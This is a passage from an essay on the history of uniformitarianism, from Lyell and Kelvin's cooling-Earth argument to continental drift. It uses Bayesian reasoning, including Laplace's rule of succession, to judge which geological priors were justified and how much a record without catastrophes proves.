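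She calls these modifications evolution, but in 1832 Lyell allowed species to vary only within fixed limits. Bartholomew finds that Lyell wrote about new species as separate creations, made to fit the conditions they would meet. In both accounts, Lyell relied on a designer to keep life suited to a changing Earth. Neither account shows that his arguments about rocks and fossils were insincere, and Bartholomew thinks Lyell believed them.

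### Lyell gives way on life

Lyell still defended non-progression in his 1851 presidential address to the Geological Society. He explained the lack of flowering plants in the Coal Measures by arguing that these rocks had formed in deltas, far from any mountain vegetation. He had also argued that mammals would probably have lived wherever conditions suited them, but the Canary Islands, which he visited in 1853 and 1854, had no native land mammals despite having existed for millions of years. In 1855 he read a paper by Wallace arguing that each new species appears close in place and time to an older one that resembles it, and he began a notebook on species in response.

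Lyell publicly gave up non-progression in *The Antiquity of Man* (1863), where he called broad progress in the history of life "an indispensable hypothesis". In the tenth edition of the *Principles* (1867–8), he accepted that Darwin had made evolution highly probable, though he still looked for ways to set humans apart.

Lyell still believed that the Earth was in a steady state. In that same edition he asked why geologists should despair of finding a "regenerating and self-sustaining power" that maintained the Earth's heat. Nobody had observed such a power, so he was appealing to an unknown cause, although in 1830 he had told geologists to try known causes first.

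### Kelvin's cooling Earth

He needed such a power because of an argument by Kelvin. Mines get hotter with depth. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones, so the Earth must be losing heat, and unless something replaces that heat, the interior must once have been hotter. Lyell had suggested that chemical reactions underground might release heat, and that electric currents might then separate the chemicals so that they could react again. Kelvin compared this to a clock that winds itself and runs forever.

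In 1865 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, published a very short paper called "The 'Doctrine of Uniformity' in Geology Briefly Refuted". He calculated how much heat the Earth would lose in 20 billion years at its present rate. That heat would warm a mass of surface rock a hundred times the size of the Earth by 100°C, and would be more than enough to melt a mass the size of the Earth. The planet could not have been losing heat at this rate for ever without an enormous supply of heat.

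Kelvin had already worked out when the cooling might have begun, in a paper he read in 1862. He imagined a solid globe that was equally hot throughout, until its surface suddenly became cool and stayed cool. Heat then escapes by conduction. At first the temperature rises very steeply just below the surface, and the slope becomes gentler as the cooling reaches deeper rock. The slope at the surface after a time *t* is

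$$G = \frac{T}{\sqrt{\pi\kappa t}} \quad\text{so}\quad t = \frac{T^2}{\pi\kappa G^2}$$

Here *T* is the starting temperature relative to the surface, and κ is the thermal diffusivity of rock, which measures how quickly a temperature change spreads through it. *G* is the temperature gradient measured in mines and wells.

Kelvin took *T* as 7,000°F, κ as 400 square feet a year, and *G* as 1°F for every 50 feet, or about 36°C per kilometre:

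$$t = \frac{7{,}000^2}{\pi \times 400 \times (1/50)^2} \approx 97{,}500{,}000 \text{ years}$$

Kelvin gave the answer as 98 million years. Because *T* is squared, a starting temperature of 10,000°F would double it to about 200 million. He also didn't know how well rock conducts heat when it is very hot, so he put the age between 20 million and 400 million years. By 1897 he had narrowed this to between 20 million and 40 million.

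The case against a steady state requires only that the Earth is losing heat faster than anything replaces it, so it does not depend on this formula. Estimating the Earth's age requires much more, including the assumption that heat has always moved through a solid interior by conduction.

### Perry's objection

John Perry, an engineer and former assistant of Kelvin's, attacked that assumption in *Nature* in January 1895. Conduction through rock is so slow that, in Kelvin's model, rock 120 kilometres down would still have about 84 per cent of its original temperature after 98 million years. Nearly all the escaped heat would therefore have come from a thin outer layer. Perry argued that the deep interior might carry heat much better than the crust, perhaps because it was partly fluid and could circulate. The interior would then keep supplying heat to the base of the crust, and the gradient near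 the surface would stay steep for far longer.

A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that a thin solid lid covers an interior that is always well mixed, and that a cubic metre of the interior stores as much heat as a cubic metre of surface rock. With *R* as the Earth's radius, the interior cools at a rate of

$$\frac{3\kappa G}{R}$$

Kelvin's figures for κ and *G* give a cooling rate of about 640°C per billion years. Dense rock and metal at depth store more heat than this calculation assumes, so the actual cooling would be slower. In Kelvin's solid globe, by contrast, the gradient would have fallen to about 11°C per kilometre after a billion years, less than a third of the value he used. A steep gradient is therefore evidence of a young Earth only if the interior does not circulate. Perry thought an age of 2 or 3 billion years was possible.

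Geologists now think the mantle circulates. It is nearly all solid, but hot rock can creep a few centimetres a year, which is fast enough for Perry's argument.

Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, and in 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde reported that radium constantly gives off heat. In 2007 the geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter argued that adding this heat to Kelvin's model would not have corrected it, although people often blame his error on his ignorance of radioactivity. If heat moved only by conduction, radioactive heat from deep in the Earth would hardly have reached the surface in 98 million years.

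Radioactive elements in the crust matter more, because they are concentrated close to the surface. They may supply about half of the heat flow under the continents. If they accounted for half of Kelvin's gradient, *G* in his formula would halve and the age would quadruple to about 390 million years, which is still less than a tenth of the real age.

In 1956 Clair Patterson used the decay of uranium to lead in meteorites to date the Earth at 4.55 billion years, far older than Kelvin had estimated. Kelvin was still right that the Earth is running down. Radioactive heat slows the cooling of the interior, but it is not the self-sustaining power that Lyell wanted, because the radioactive elements are gradually used up. Uranium-238 has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years and potassium-40 one of about 1.25 billion, so these elements produced several times as much heat when the Earth was young.

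### Cooling, brightening and oxygen

The chemistry of ancient lavas, including komatiites, suggests that the upper mantle was about 100 to 250°C hotter 3 billion years ago than now. A hotter mantle probably melted more easily and may have circulated differently, which also bears on uniformity of rate.

Kelvin thought that the Sun was running down too. It is actually getting brighter. Nuclear fusion in its core turns hydrogen into helium, which leaves fewer particles to hold up the layers above. The core contracts and heats up, and fusion speeds up. In 1981 the astrophysicist Douglas Gough gave a convenient approximation:

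$$\frac{L(t)}{L_{\text{now}}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.4\,(1 - t/t_{\text{now}})}$$

*L* is the Sun's brightness and *t* is its age, now about 4.6 billion years. At *t* = 0 the formula gives 71 per cent of the present brightness.

The Earth's surface has not warmed in step with the Sun's brightening, probably because the early air held more greenhouse gas. Warm, wet conditions speed up the weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, so weathering could have weakened the greenhouse effect as the Sun brightened. If that is right, Lyell's "fluctuation about a mean" describes surface temperature fairly well over much of the Earth's history, but only because two long trends have roughly cancelled. They will not cancel forever. In about a billion years the Sun will be about 10 per cent brighter, and many climate models predict that the Earth will then start to lose its oceans.

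Oxygen has risen from almost nothing to 21 per cent of the air. Some of the best evidence comes from old river gravels. Uraninite, an ore of uranium, dissolves readily in water that contains oxygen, so it rarely survives transport by modern rivers. Yet South African gravels more than 2.5 billion years old contain rounded grains of it. Separate evidence comes from an unusual mixture of sulphur isotopes, which forms when ultraviolet light acts on sulphur gases in air without oxygen. The mixture is common in older rocks and disappears between about 2.4 and 2.3 billion years ago.

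Oxygen has risen unevenly since then, and there may have been more of it 300 million years ago than there is now, but the air has not returned to its original state. A geologist who finds an undated river gravel full of rounded uraninite can therefore infer that the gravel is probably more than 2.3 billion years old. If old conditions returned, as Lyell believed, the grains would be much weaker evidence of the gravel's age.

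## Which uniformities were justified and which were dogma

Uniformity of state turned out to be false, but that doesn't make everyone who believed it a dogmatist. A bet against a double six is a good bet even if the double six comes up. To judge a geologist's prior, we have to ask what evidence he had and how he treated it, and ignore what people discovered after his death.

### What makes a prior a dogma

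A prior is justified if it fits the evidence of its day, it leaves every serious rival a probability above zero, and the person who holds it can say what observation would overturn it. A prior that fails any of these conditions is a dogma.

The cost of a zero is easy to calculate. Suppose that a geologist gives a giant flood a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, then finds evidence that is 100,000 times more probable if the flood happened than if it didn't. Her prior odds are 1 to 9,999, so Bayes' rule gives

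$$\frac{1}{9{,}999} \times 100{,}000 \approx 10$$

Odds of 10 to 1 are a probability of about 91 per cent. If a colleague's prior is zero, multiplying it by 100,000 still gives zero, so the colleague remains certain that there was no flood.

A tiny prior does much less harm than a prior of zero. If each independent clue favours the flood by a factor of ten, a person who starts at odds of 1 to *N* needs log₁₀ *N* clues to reach even odds. That is four clues from odds of 1 to 10,000, and nine from odds of 1 to a billion. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid priors of zero "Cromwell's rule", after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that they might be mistaken.

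Few people assign a rival hypothesis a prior of zero. More often, they grant that it is possible and then adjust their own hypothesis whenever the evidence goes against it. If the adjusted hypothesis always makes the evidence as probable as the rival does, the likelihood ratio is always one and the posterior always equals the prior. It therefore matters whether a geologist can name an observation that would change his mind, even if he sincerely gives the rival a probability of a few per cent.

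### The four claims in a probability model

Each of the four uniformities corresponds to a different part of a model of past events. Suppose that a geologist wants to know how many events larger than size *s* a particular cause, number *i* on her list, produced between two dates. The expected number is

$$N_i(s) = \int_{t_1}^{t_2} \lambda_i(t)\, P_i(S > s \mid t)\, dt$$

Here λ<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) is the number of events per year that the cause produces at time *t*, and *P<sub>i</sub>* is the fraction of them larger than *s*. If the events are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*<sup>−*N*</sup>.

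Uniformity of law fixes the form of the model, including the physics that connects a flood to the boulders it leaves. Uniformity of process supplies the list of causes. Uniformity of rate keeps each cause's probability per unit of time constant, which statisticians call "stationarity", and keeps its largest possible size about the same as today. Uniformity of state rules out any long-term trend in the conditions that this probability and size depend on, such as the heat of the mantle.

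A geologist can hold each of these as an expectation or as an absolute rule.

| Claim | Part of the model | As an expectation | As an absolute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The equations linking causes to traces | Treat them as constant unless measurements show a change | No measurement could count against them |
| Process | The list of causes | Known causes get most of the probability | Unknown causes get none |
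| Rate | The frequency and largest size of each cause | Present values are the first estimate | Anything beyond present values gets zero |
| State | The long-term trend | Assume none until the evidence shows one | Every trend gets zero |

Assuming a limit on the size of floods can greatly change how many large ones we expect. In a hypothetical valley, a flood of more than 1,000 cubic metres per second comes about once a year, and each tenfold increase in size makes floods a hundred times rarer. A flood of more than 100,000 cubic metres per second therefore comes about once in 10,000 years, and a million years should contain about a hundred of them. People with 200 years of records will probably have seen nothing much above 15,000. If they treat the largest flood on record as the permanent maximum, they expect no floods above 100,000 in the same million years. Real floods have a maximum, because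 a valley can only receive so much water, but the largest recorded flood is a poor estimate of it.

Bursts of violent activity separated by long calms would violate uniformity of rate without producing any overall trend, so the model also shows why someone could accept uniformity of state but reject uniformity of rate.

### Gould's charge against Lyell

Gould thought that geologists had come to believe the absolute rules because Lyell had "pulled a fast one", as he wrote in a passage of *Time's Arrow, Time's Cycle* that Dresow quotes. On his account, Lyell used "uniformity" for claims about scientific method and for claims about the Earth, then argued that since every working scientist had to accept the method, the claims about the Earth must be true as well.

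In the model's terms, Lyell's readers would have agreed to the equations and the list of causes, and then found that they had also agreed to the frequencies and maximum sizes.

The geologist Michael Rampino gives a similar account in *Reexamining Lyell's Laws*. He regards the *Principles* as a legal brief in which Lyell, who had trained as a lawyer, started from a view of the Earth and picked examples to support it. Rampino thinks the brief won over scientific opinion and that generations of textbooks then passed the doctrine on. The article's summary refers to "long-standing dogmas within geology".

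Lyell did argue like an advocate. He stated his conclusion in a letter to Murchison a year before the first volume appeared, and he gave a few small jaws from Stonesfield more weight than most of the fossil record. But Gould and Rampino also make a claim about Lyell's readers, and we can't judge that claim without knowing what other geologists believed.

### What other geologists believed

Dresow argues that Lyell's more able readers distinguished his method from his substantive claims. One reviewer gave "unqualified acceptance" to explaining the past by causes that still operate today, and added that most European geologists did the same. Murchison accepted the method but not the claim that these causes had always acted with the same intensity, and Sedgwick drew the same distinction. In 1869 Huxley still refused to rank uniformitarianism above catastrophism.

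By the end of the century, the word "uniformitarianism" had a looser meaning. William Morris Davis, a leading American student of landforms, wrote in 1895 that the term, "reasonably understood", did not rigidly limit past processes to present rates. He took it to mean matching observed effects with causes capable of producing them. He knew that some authors read Hutton, Playfair and Lyell more strictly, and he thought his own "rather elastic" version was safer from objections.

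The most influential theorists of the period weren't strict Lyellians either. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess wanted uniform change to include events nobody had seen, such as massive floods and large movements of the crust. The American geologist Thomas Chamberlin called himself a "qualified uniformitarian", though he believed that a shrinking Earth went through periodic upheavals. Dresow points out that early twentieth-century histories of geology treated Lyell as important but not pivotal.

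In 1929 the American palaeontologist Edward Berry published a defence of the view that physical conditions had always changed slowly. He doubted that "a single protest" could shake the established tradition of Chamberlin's upheavals. Berry may have exaggerated his isolation, but Francis Shepard, who disliked Chamberlin's theory for different reasons, had reported in 1923 that American geologists generally accepted it. Shepard also wrote that most textbook authors described the ends of the Palaeozoic era and the Cretaceous period as times of great worldwide disturbance. His report is hard to reconcile with Rampino's account of an unbroken textbook tradition, at least in America.

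Britain may have been an exception. Dresow concedes that uniformitarianism was dominant there in the last decades of the nineteenth century, so his evidence of its eclipse comes mostly from the United States and continental Europe.

He thinks that Lyell came back into fashion in the 1940s, and that the revival also spread the idea that uniformitarianism means the constancy of natural law. Lyell's earlier period out of fashion doesn't prove that the revival changed the word's meaning, which could have changed for other reasons. But the dates would help explain Gould's view. He published his first paper in 1965, about twenty years into the revival, and may have mistaken the opinions of the geologists around him for a tradition going back to 1830. Gould could then have been right that some of his colleagues were dogmatic about rates, but wrong about when and how they became so.

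### A dogma without Lyell

Chamberlin's theory of periodic diastrophism is a useful test of the criterion, because its supporters gave up uniformity of rate and still ended up with something close to a dogma. Diastrophism is large-scale movement of the crust. Chamberlin thought that the continents rose all over the world from time to time. Shallow seas drained off them, mountains formed, and the climate became colder and drier. Erosion then wore the land down until the seas returned. Marine animals diversified while the shallow seas were spreading and died out when they shrank.

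Richard Swann Lull, a dinosaur specialist at Yale, extended this to land animals in a 1916–17 lecture called "The pulse of life". His chart set a curve of evolutionary activity beside curves of climate and uplift. He claimed that the changes coincided too often and too exactly to be explained by chance. But the life curve had no units, only the word "Pulsations", and Lull used dotted lines where "theory precedes the recorded fact". A curve drawn partly from a theory is weak evidence for that theory. In a March 2025 essay, Dresow calls the lecture "a mostly flat-footed attempt" to find the causes of evolution in movements of the Earth.

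Doubts about periodic diastrophism built up for decades. Shepard concluded in 1923 that diastrophism had been continuous. Simpson linked new groups of animals to episodes of mountain building in 1944, but in 1949 he reported "little support" for simultaneous worldwide crises at the boundaries between periods and eras. Yet in 1952 Lloyd Henbest still called periodic diastrophism the prevailing concept in American geology.

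Dresow argues that the idea of worldwide pulses was hard to refute because it had become a way of looking at layered rocks. Geologists who expected pulses would tend to match an uplift in Europe with the American uplift closest to it in age, and count the match as evidence for a pulse. They could have tested the idea by dating the two uplifts separately and agreeing in advance how large a gap would count against it, but good radiometric dates for most such rocks came later.

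### Schuchert and continental drift

Charles Schuchert (1858–1942), a colleague of Lull's at Yale, helped him prepare that chart. Schuchert was also one of the main opponents of continental drift, and historians disagree about how much uniformitarianism had to do with that opposition.

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart. The coasts on either side of the Atlantic fit together, and some of their rocks match. *Glossopteris*, an extinct seed plant, left fossils in South America, Africa, India and Australia. *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (Oreskes, 1999) reports that American earth scientists were united against the theory and that some called it "unscientific".

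Several geologists proposed explanations for what moved the continents. Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, rejects the common claim that geologists dismissed drift because they had no such explanation. Reginald Daly of Harvard suggested that continents slid downhill over a glassy layer. The Irish geologist John Joly thought that radioactive heat melted the layer from time to time, and Arthur Holmes in Britain proposed slow currents in the mantle, which is close to the modern answer. These theories needed the rock beneath the continents to yield, and Scandinavia provided a present-day example, since it is still rising after the ice sheet that weighed it down melted. But this was evidence only of vertical movement, so opponents could still doubt that continents moved sideways.

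Wegener's manner offended people too. The British geologist Philip Lake called him "quite devoid of critical faculty", but *Plate tectonics* notes that both sides used strong language, and attributes the heat of the argument mainly to how much was at stake.

Oreskes gives three reasons for the American reaction to continental drift. Chamberlin had taught Americans to weigh several hypotheses against the evidence, and Wegener seemed to have settled on one and then looked for support. Drift also conflicted with the American version of isostasy, the principle that the crust floats on denser material. American surveyors had made very accurate predictions by assuming that mountains stand high because their rock is less dense. Drift implied instead that mountains stand high because the crust has been squeezed and thickened. The third reason is uniformitarianism.

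She argues that Schuchert took uniformitarianism to mean that the Earth's details kept changing while its large-scale pattern stayed the same. His work also relied on it. Historical geologists used fossil animals to infer ancient climate zones, assuming that tropical latitudes had tropical animals. A different arrangement of continents would have changed the winds and currents, and the inference might fail. Schuchert had struggled with the connections between continents for at least fifteen years, and accepting drift would have felt to him almost like giving up historical geology.

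Dresow's 2025 essay makes it hard to describe this opposition to drift as loyalty to Lyell. Schuchert taught that "disturbances" and larger "revolutions" had interrupted the Earth's history, so he can't have opposed drift out of a belief in constant rates. Dresow ends by asking whether periodic diastrophism shaped American attitudes to drift. There is some reason to think it did, because Chamberlin believed that the ocean basins were permanent and praised a colleague in 1915 for holding to "the essential permanency of the continents".

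The American geologist James Dwight Dana had developed the idea of permanent continents as part of a theory in which the Earth cooled and shrank. The idea did not come from Lyell's uniformity of state, since Lyell denied that kind of trend. He also thought that land and sea constantly changed places, and his theory of climate depended on it. Krill, in *Not Getting the Drift*, a self-published history, blames Dana's teaching about North America, along with Schuchert's own textbooks.

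A comparison between countries also counts against a simple version of Oreskes's explanation. If respect for Lyell had been the main cause of hostility to drift, British geologists should have been at least as hostile as Americans, but she reports that drift had a better reception in Europe. The explanation still holds in a narrower form for Schuchert, who treated the present arrangement of continents as a fair guide to the past because his methods relied on it. The revolutions he taught don't contradict this, since he could believe in worldwide upheavals and still prefer fixed continents.

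In 1932 Schuchert and Bailey Willis of Stanford published two papers proposing an alternative to drift. A whole continent couldn't have sunk into the Atlantic, because light continental rock floats, but they suggested that narrow strips of land had once joined the fixed continents, let plants and animals across, and then subsided. Panama joins two continents now, and the floor of the Bering Strait was dry land during the last ice age. Land bridges met the true-cause standard better than moving continents did, because people had seen a land bridge but had not seen a continent move. Wegener thought surveys showed Greenland moving west by metres a year, but the measurements were wrong.

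The evidence that such bridges had crossed deep oceans was weak. The Bering Strait is about 85 kilometres wide and 50 metres deep, while nearly 3,000 kilometres of mostly deep water separate Brazil from West Africa. Oreskes calls the bridges "patently ad hoc", because the only evidence for them was the fossils they were meant to explain.

A rough calculation shows what is wrong with that. Suppose that the continents are fixed, and that there is a 5 per cent chance that a bridge once crossed any particular ocean. With a bridge, there is an 80 per cent chance that the two shores share fossils like these, and without one the chance is 1 per cent. The probability of shared fossils on fixed continents is then

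$$0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.01 \approx 0.05$$

If drift makes the shared fossils 80 per cent probable, the likelihood ratio is about 16 in favour of drift, or about 260 for two oceans that need separate bridges. But someone who adds a bridge wherever the fossils match compares 80 per cent with 80 per cent, gets a ratio of one each time, and never has to change his mind. The ratios of 16 and 260 depend on how common bridges are assumed to have been. If half of all oceans had once had a bridge, the ratio for two oceans would be only about 4, so Schuchert and Willis needed independent evidence that such bridges were common.

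In the early 1920s Schuchert's low prior for continental drift was reasonable, because the American surveys supported it and Wegener had made mistakes. By 1932 his belief in fixed continents was dogma, because he and Willis could explain away any contrary fossil by proposing a land bridge. He was not dogmatic about everything. In 1929, when he was past seventy, he wrote that the Cambrian, Ordovician and Cretaceous periods did not fit periodic diastrophism, a theory he had taught for years.

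The South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a large collection of evidence for drift in 1937, but it had little effect in North America. Opinion eventually changed because of evidence that a land bridge couldn't explain. In the 1950s British physicists measured the magnetism of old rocks, which shows where the magnetic poles lay when the rocks formed. If the poles had moved and the continents hadn't, rocks on every continent should record the same path, but those in India and Australia recorded different ones. Then Fred Vine, Drummond Matthews and Lawrence Morley predicted that new sea floor spreading from mid-ocean ridges would carry stripes of normal and reversed magnetism, and by 1966 researchers had confirmed the prediction.

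Within a few years most geologists accepted moving plates. They could hardly have done so if they had given drift a prior of zero, as Lyell did with extraordinary violence in his letter. Oreskes would add that the evidence wasn't the only reason, because by then geologists had already loosened or abandoned the commitments that had counted against Wegener.

### Verdicts for 1830, 1900 and today

Lyell died in 1875, so the verdicts for 1900 and today concern only the profession.

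| Claim | 1830 | 1900 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Justified for Lyell and his opponents | Justified | Justified and partly tested |
| Process | Dogma in Lyell's letter; justified as most geologists used it | Justified | Justified, but weaker for very old rocks |
| Rate | Dogma in Lyell's letter; most geologists rejected it | Justified as a first estimate | False as a rule, useful as a first estimate |
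| State | Defensible for life, poor for the Earth's heat; few shared Lyell's view | Refuted | False over the Earth's whole history |

In 1830 the best evidence that the laws of nature stay the same came from astronomy. Newton's laws gave roughly the right dates for eclipses recorded more than two thousand years earlier, and a large error would have been obvious. By 1900 astronomers had also found the spectral lines of familiar elements in starlight, some of which had left its stars centuries earlier, so atoms seemed to have behaved the same way far away and long ago. The recent discovery of radioactivity showed that physicists didn't know all the laws, but it didn't show that any law had changed. Measurements from the natural reactor at Oklo and from modern atomic clocks now put numerical limits on how much one physical constant could have changed.

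**Process.** In his letter to Murchison, Lyell gave every cause not now acting a prior of zero. He later broke this rule himself by hoping for an unknown power that would renew the Earth's heat. Herschel and Whewell both left room for new causes, and Davis was still using the rule in this spirit in 1895. A geologist could follow the rule carefully and still get the wrong answer. In the 1890s Grove Karl Gilbert took an impact seriously enough to search for buried iron at what is now called Meteor Crater in Arizona, but he found none and settled on a steam explosion. Page (2021) describes actualism as geologists' preferred method today. The method deserves less confidence for rocks that formed before the air contained oxygen.

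**Rate.** Lyell's "never" fails the criterion outright. His book's milder claim, that worldwide convulsions had not caused most geological change, was a respectable hypothesis in 1830, though he had no measurements from the distant past to test it against Murchison's. His opponents were often more willing to change their minds than their reputation suggests. In the same address that attacked Lyell, Sedgwick withdrew his earlier belief that one great flood had laid down the gravels scattered across Europe.

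By 1900 present rates of deposition were useful as a first estimate of past rates, and they gave geologists a reason to doubt Kelvin's age for the Earth. Geikie estimated that the layered rocks alone took at least 73 million years to form, well above the 40 million that Kelvin still allowed for the whole Earth. Geologists could have reconciled the two figures by supposing that sediment once piled up much faster, but those who trusted present rates were closer to the truth.

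Some geologists later held the claim more rigidly, as J Harlen Bretz found when he argued from 1923 that an enormous flood had carved the Channeled Scablands of Washington State. Geologists today usually hold that the process stays the same but "the rate doesn't have to be the same", as a geologist explains in Scientific American's *An Excellent Point About Uniformitarianism*.

Lyell's case for uniformity of state was better for life than for heat. Few people had searched the oldest rocks for mammals, but the French geologist Louis Cordier had already published temperature measurements from mines in 1827 that suggested the Earth was losing heat. Most geologists at the time believed in a cooling globe or a progression of life, and they had the better evidence on both. Lyell eventually accepted the progression of life, so he had never given it a prior of zero, despite what he told Mantell.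 In 1868 he was still looking for a way to avoid the conclusion that the Earth was cooling.

By 1900 Kelvin's argument and the fossil record had refuted the claim that conditions on Earth stay broadly the same, though it remains a good approximation over short periods. The Sun brightens by about a ten-thousandth of one per cent in 10,000 years, which a geologist studying the end of the last ice age can ignore. But 3 billion years ago the Sun was about a fifth fainter than it is today, and anyone studying rocks of that age has to allow for the difference.

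## How much a record without catastrophe proves

Lyell had written records of many earthquakes and eruptions but of no worldwide convulsion, and he took this as a guide to the rest of the Earth's past. A record without catastrophes is some evidence against them, but how strong that evidence is depends mainly on how long the record is compared with the usual gap between such catastrophes.

### Laplace's rule of succession

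In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule for estimating the chance of an event from a series of trials. If the event has happened in *S* out of *T* trials, the chance that it will happen in the next one is

$$\frac{S+1}{T+2}$$

Laplace assumed that the event has some fixed probability *p*, and that before the trials *p* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. We can picture *p* as a point thrown at random onto a line from 0 to 1. Each trial is another point thrown at random, and the event happens if that point lands to the left of *p*. After *T* trials there are *T* + 1 points, which divide the line into *T* + 2 gaps. If we know only the order of the points, the next one is equally likely to fall into any gap. The event has happened *S* times, so *S* points and *S* + 1 gaps lie to the left of *p*.

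Calculus gives the same answer, by averaging *p* with more weight on the values that make the record more probable:

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p \cdot p^S(1-p)^{T-S}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^S(1-p)^{T-S}\,dp} = \frac{S+1}{T+2}$$

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of an event in the eleventh trial, after ten without one, is 1 in 12. The estimate falls as more trials pass without an event but never reaches zero. It therefore satisfies Cromwell's rule, which reserves a probability of zero for logical impossibilities.

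A coin toss is obviously one trial, but nature doesn't divide time into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, show the trouble this causes with an imaginary region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. Ada, the chief seismologist, counts the decade as one trial. Laplace's rule gives her a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade, and so a 2/3 chance of another quiet one. Her assistant Byron counts ten trials of a year each. He multiplies the chances of ten more quiet years in a row:

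$$\frac{11}{12} \times \frac{12}{13} \times \cdots \times \frac{20}{21} = \frac{11}{21}$$

Ada gets 67 per cent and Byron gets 52 per cent, although they have looked at the same seismograph for the same ten years. A colleague who counted in months would get 121/241, just over 50 per cent.

They disagree because they started with different probabilities for a quiet decade. Ada applied her prior to whole decades, which gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2 before she looked at any records. Byron applied the same prior to single years, which gave a quiet decade a probability of only 1/11.

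### A version that does not depend on the unit of time

Sevilla and Erdil replace the trials with events that arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year. The chance of no event in *T* years is then *e*<sup>−λ*T*</sup>. They look for a prior on λ that stays the same whether people measure time in days or centuries, and only a prior proportional to 1/λ does. It gives equal weight to every tenfold range of rates, so the range from once in 10 years to once in 100 years gets the same weight as the range from once in 1,000 years to once in 10,000 years.

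This prior breaks down if the record contains no events. The tenfold ranges go on for ever towards zero, and rates close to zero fit a quiet record perfectly, so they swallow all the probability and the chance of a future event comes out as nothing. Sevilla and Erdil solve this by adding one "virtual" event to the count. The probability density for λ after *T* quiet years is then *Te*<sup>−λ*T*</sup>, and the chance of a further *t* quiet years is

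$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, T e^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

The chance of at least one event in those *t* years is therefore *t*/(*T* + *t*), which is exactly 1/2 for Ada and Byron's region. Byron's answer would approach 1/2 if he divided the decade into shorter and shorter trials.

After 3,000 years without a catastrophe, the formula gives a chance of 100/3,100, or about 3.2 per cent, of one in the next century. After 300,000 such years, the chance is 100/300,100, or about 0.03 per cent.

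The virtual event makes very low rates improbable from the start, so the formula overestimates the chance of an event when there is good reason to think it is very rare. At the Alvarez team's rate of one in 100 million years, the chance of an impact by an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across is one in a million per century. Given only a 3,000-year record with no such impact, the formula gives 3.2 per cent, which is about 32,000 times too high.

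Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their formula in such cases. They recommend the work of Tom Davidson, who takes his starting probability from a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar to the one in question. A simple way to include such knowledge is to count it as *T*₀ extra quiet years:

$$\frac{t}{T_0 + T + t}$$

If we estimate from similar events that the rate is about one in a million years, *T*₀ is a million. The chance of a catastrophe in the next century then starts at 1 in 10,001, and 3,000 years without one lower it only to 1 in 10,031. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the reference class, and a poorly chosen class will make it unreliable.

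The prior matters less once a record contains several events. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance of an earthquake of at least magnitude 8 in Chile between mid-2022 and the start of 2030. They got 62 per cent from the last three such earthquakes, while Laplace's rule, counting in months, gave 76 per cent. They got 56 per cent from the fourteen since 1906, while Laplace's rule, counting in years, gave about 60 per cent.

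### What Lyell's records could not exclude

An observation window is the period in which an event would have been recorded if it had happened. For a worldwide convulsion, Lyell's window was perhaps 3,000 years, a generous estimate, since few societies kept written records for that long. *Global Risk From Extreme Geophysical Events* (McGuire, 2006) gives average gaps between geophysical events with severe, far-reaching effects that range from 100 years to 100 million years.

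If a catastrophe happens once in 100 million years on average, the chance that a window of 3,000 years contains none is

$$e^{-3{,}000/100{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.99997$$

If the catastrophe never happens, the chance of a record without one is 1. The likelihood ratio in favour of "never" over "once in 100 million years" is about 1.00003. A geologist who gave the two hypotheses equal odds before consulting the historical record would be 50.001 per cent sure of "never" afterwards.

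Against more frequent catastrophes the same records count for much more, as the probabilities of an empty window show.

| Average gap between events | No events in 3,000 years | No events in 300,000 years |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 years | 5% | Practically zero |
| 10,000 years | 74% | Practically zero |
| 100,000 years | 97% | 5% |
| 1 million years | 99.7% | 74% |
| 100 million years | 99.997% | 99.7% |

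Lyell could fairly reject a worldwide convulsion every thousand years, since his records gave a likelihood ratio of about 20 against it. But most catastrophists proposed only a handful of convulsions over the whole history of the rocks, and his records provided almost no evidence about those.

The 5 per cent in the first line is *e*⁻³, or about 0.05. Statisticians use the same number in the rule of three. If an event has not happened in *T* years, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below about 3/*T*, because a higher rate would leave the record empty less than 5 per cent of the time. With Sevilla and Erdil's virtual event, the probability that the rate is below 3/*T* is also 95 per cent.

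A record of 3,000 years without a catastrophe sets an upper limit of one event per 1,000 years, but the true rate could be a million times lower. To lower that limit to one event in 100 million years, geologists would need 300 million years of complete records without a catastrophe.

Observers can make up for a short record of local catastrophes by combining records from many places. A hundred valleys with 300 years of records each give 30,000 valley-years, as long as the valleys are alike and one storm doesn't flood many of them at once. Nobody can do this for a catastrophe that affects the whole Earth.

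### Reading eruptions from rock and ice

Geologists can look further back by searching for the deposits that large events leave behind. They have done this thoroughly for explosive eruptions, whose magnitude they define as

$$M = \log_{10}(\text{erupted mass in kilograms}) - 7$$

Each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much erupted material. An eruption of magnitude 8 or above, called a "super-eruption", throws out at least a trillion tonnes, more than 150 times as much as Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines did in 1991. None has happened in recorded history.

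Geologists miss many old eruptions. Deligne, Coles and Sparks (2010), in *Recurrence rates of large explosive volcanic eruptions*, estimated that an eruption of magnitude 6 before AD 1 has only about a 20 per cent chance of appearing in the record. Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, used data that include an eruption from as recently as 1808 that nobody had traced to a volcano.

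An empty record is weaker evidence if some events go undetected. If events occur independently at an average rate of λ per year, and each has a probability *q* of leaving a trace that somebody later finds, the chance of an empty record over *T* years is *e*<sup>−λ*qT*</sup>. If *q* is 20 per cent, 10,000 years without a known eruption provide only as much evidence as 2,000 years without one in a complete record.

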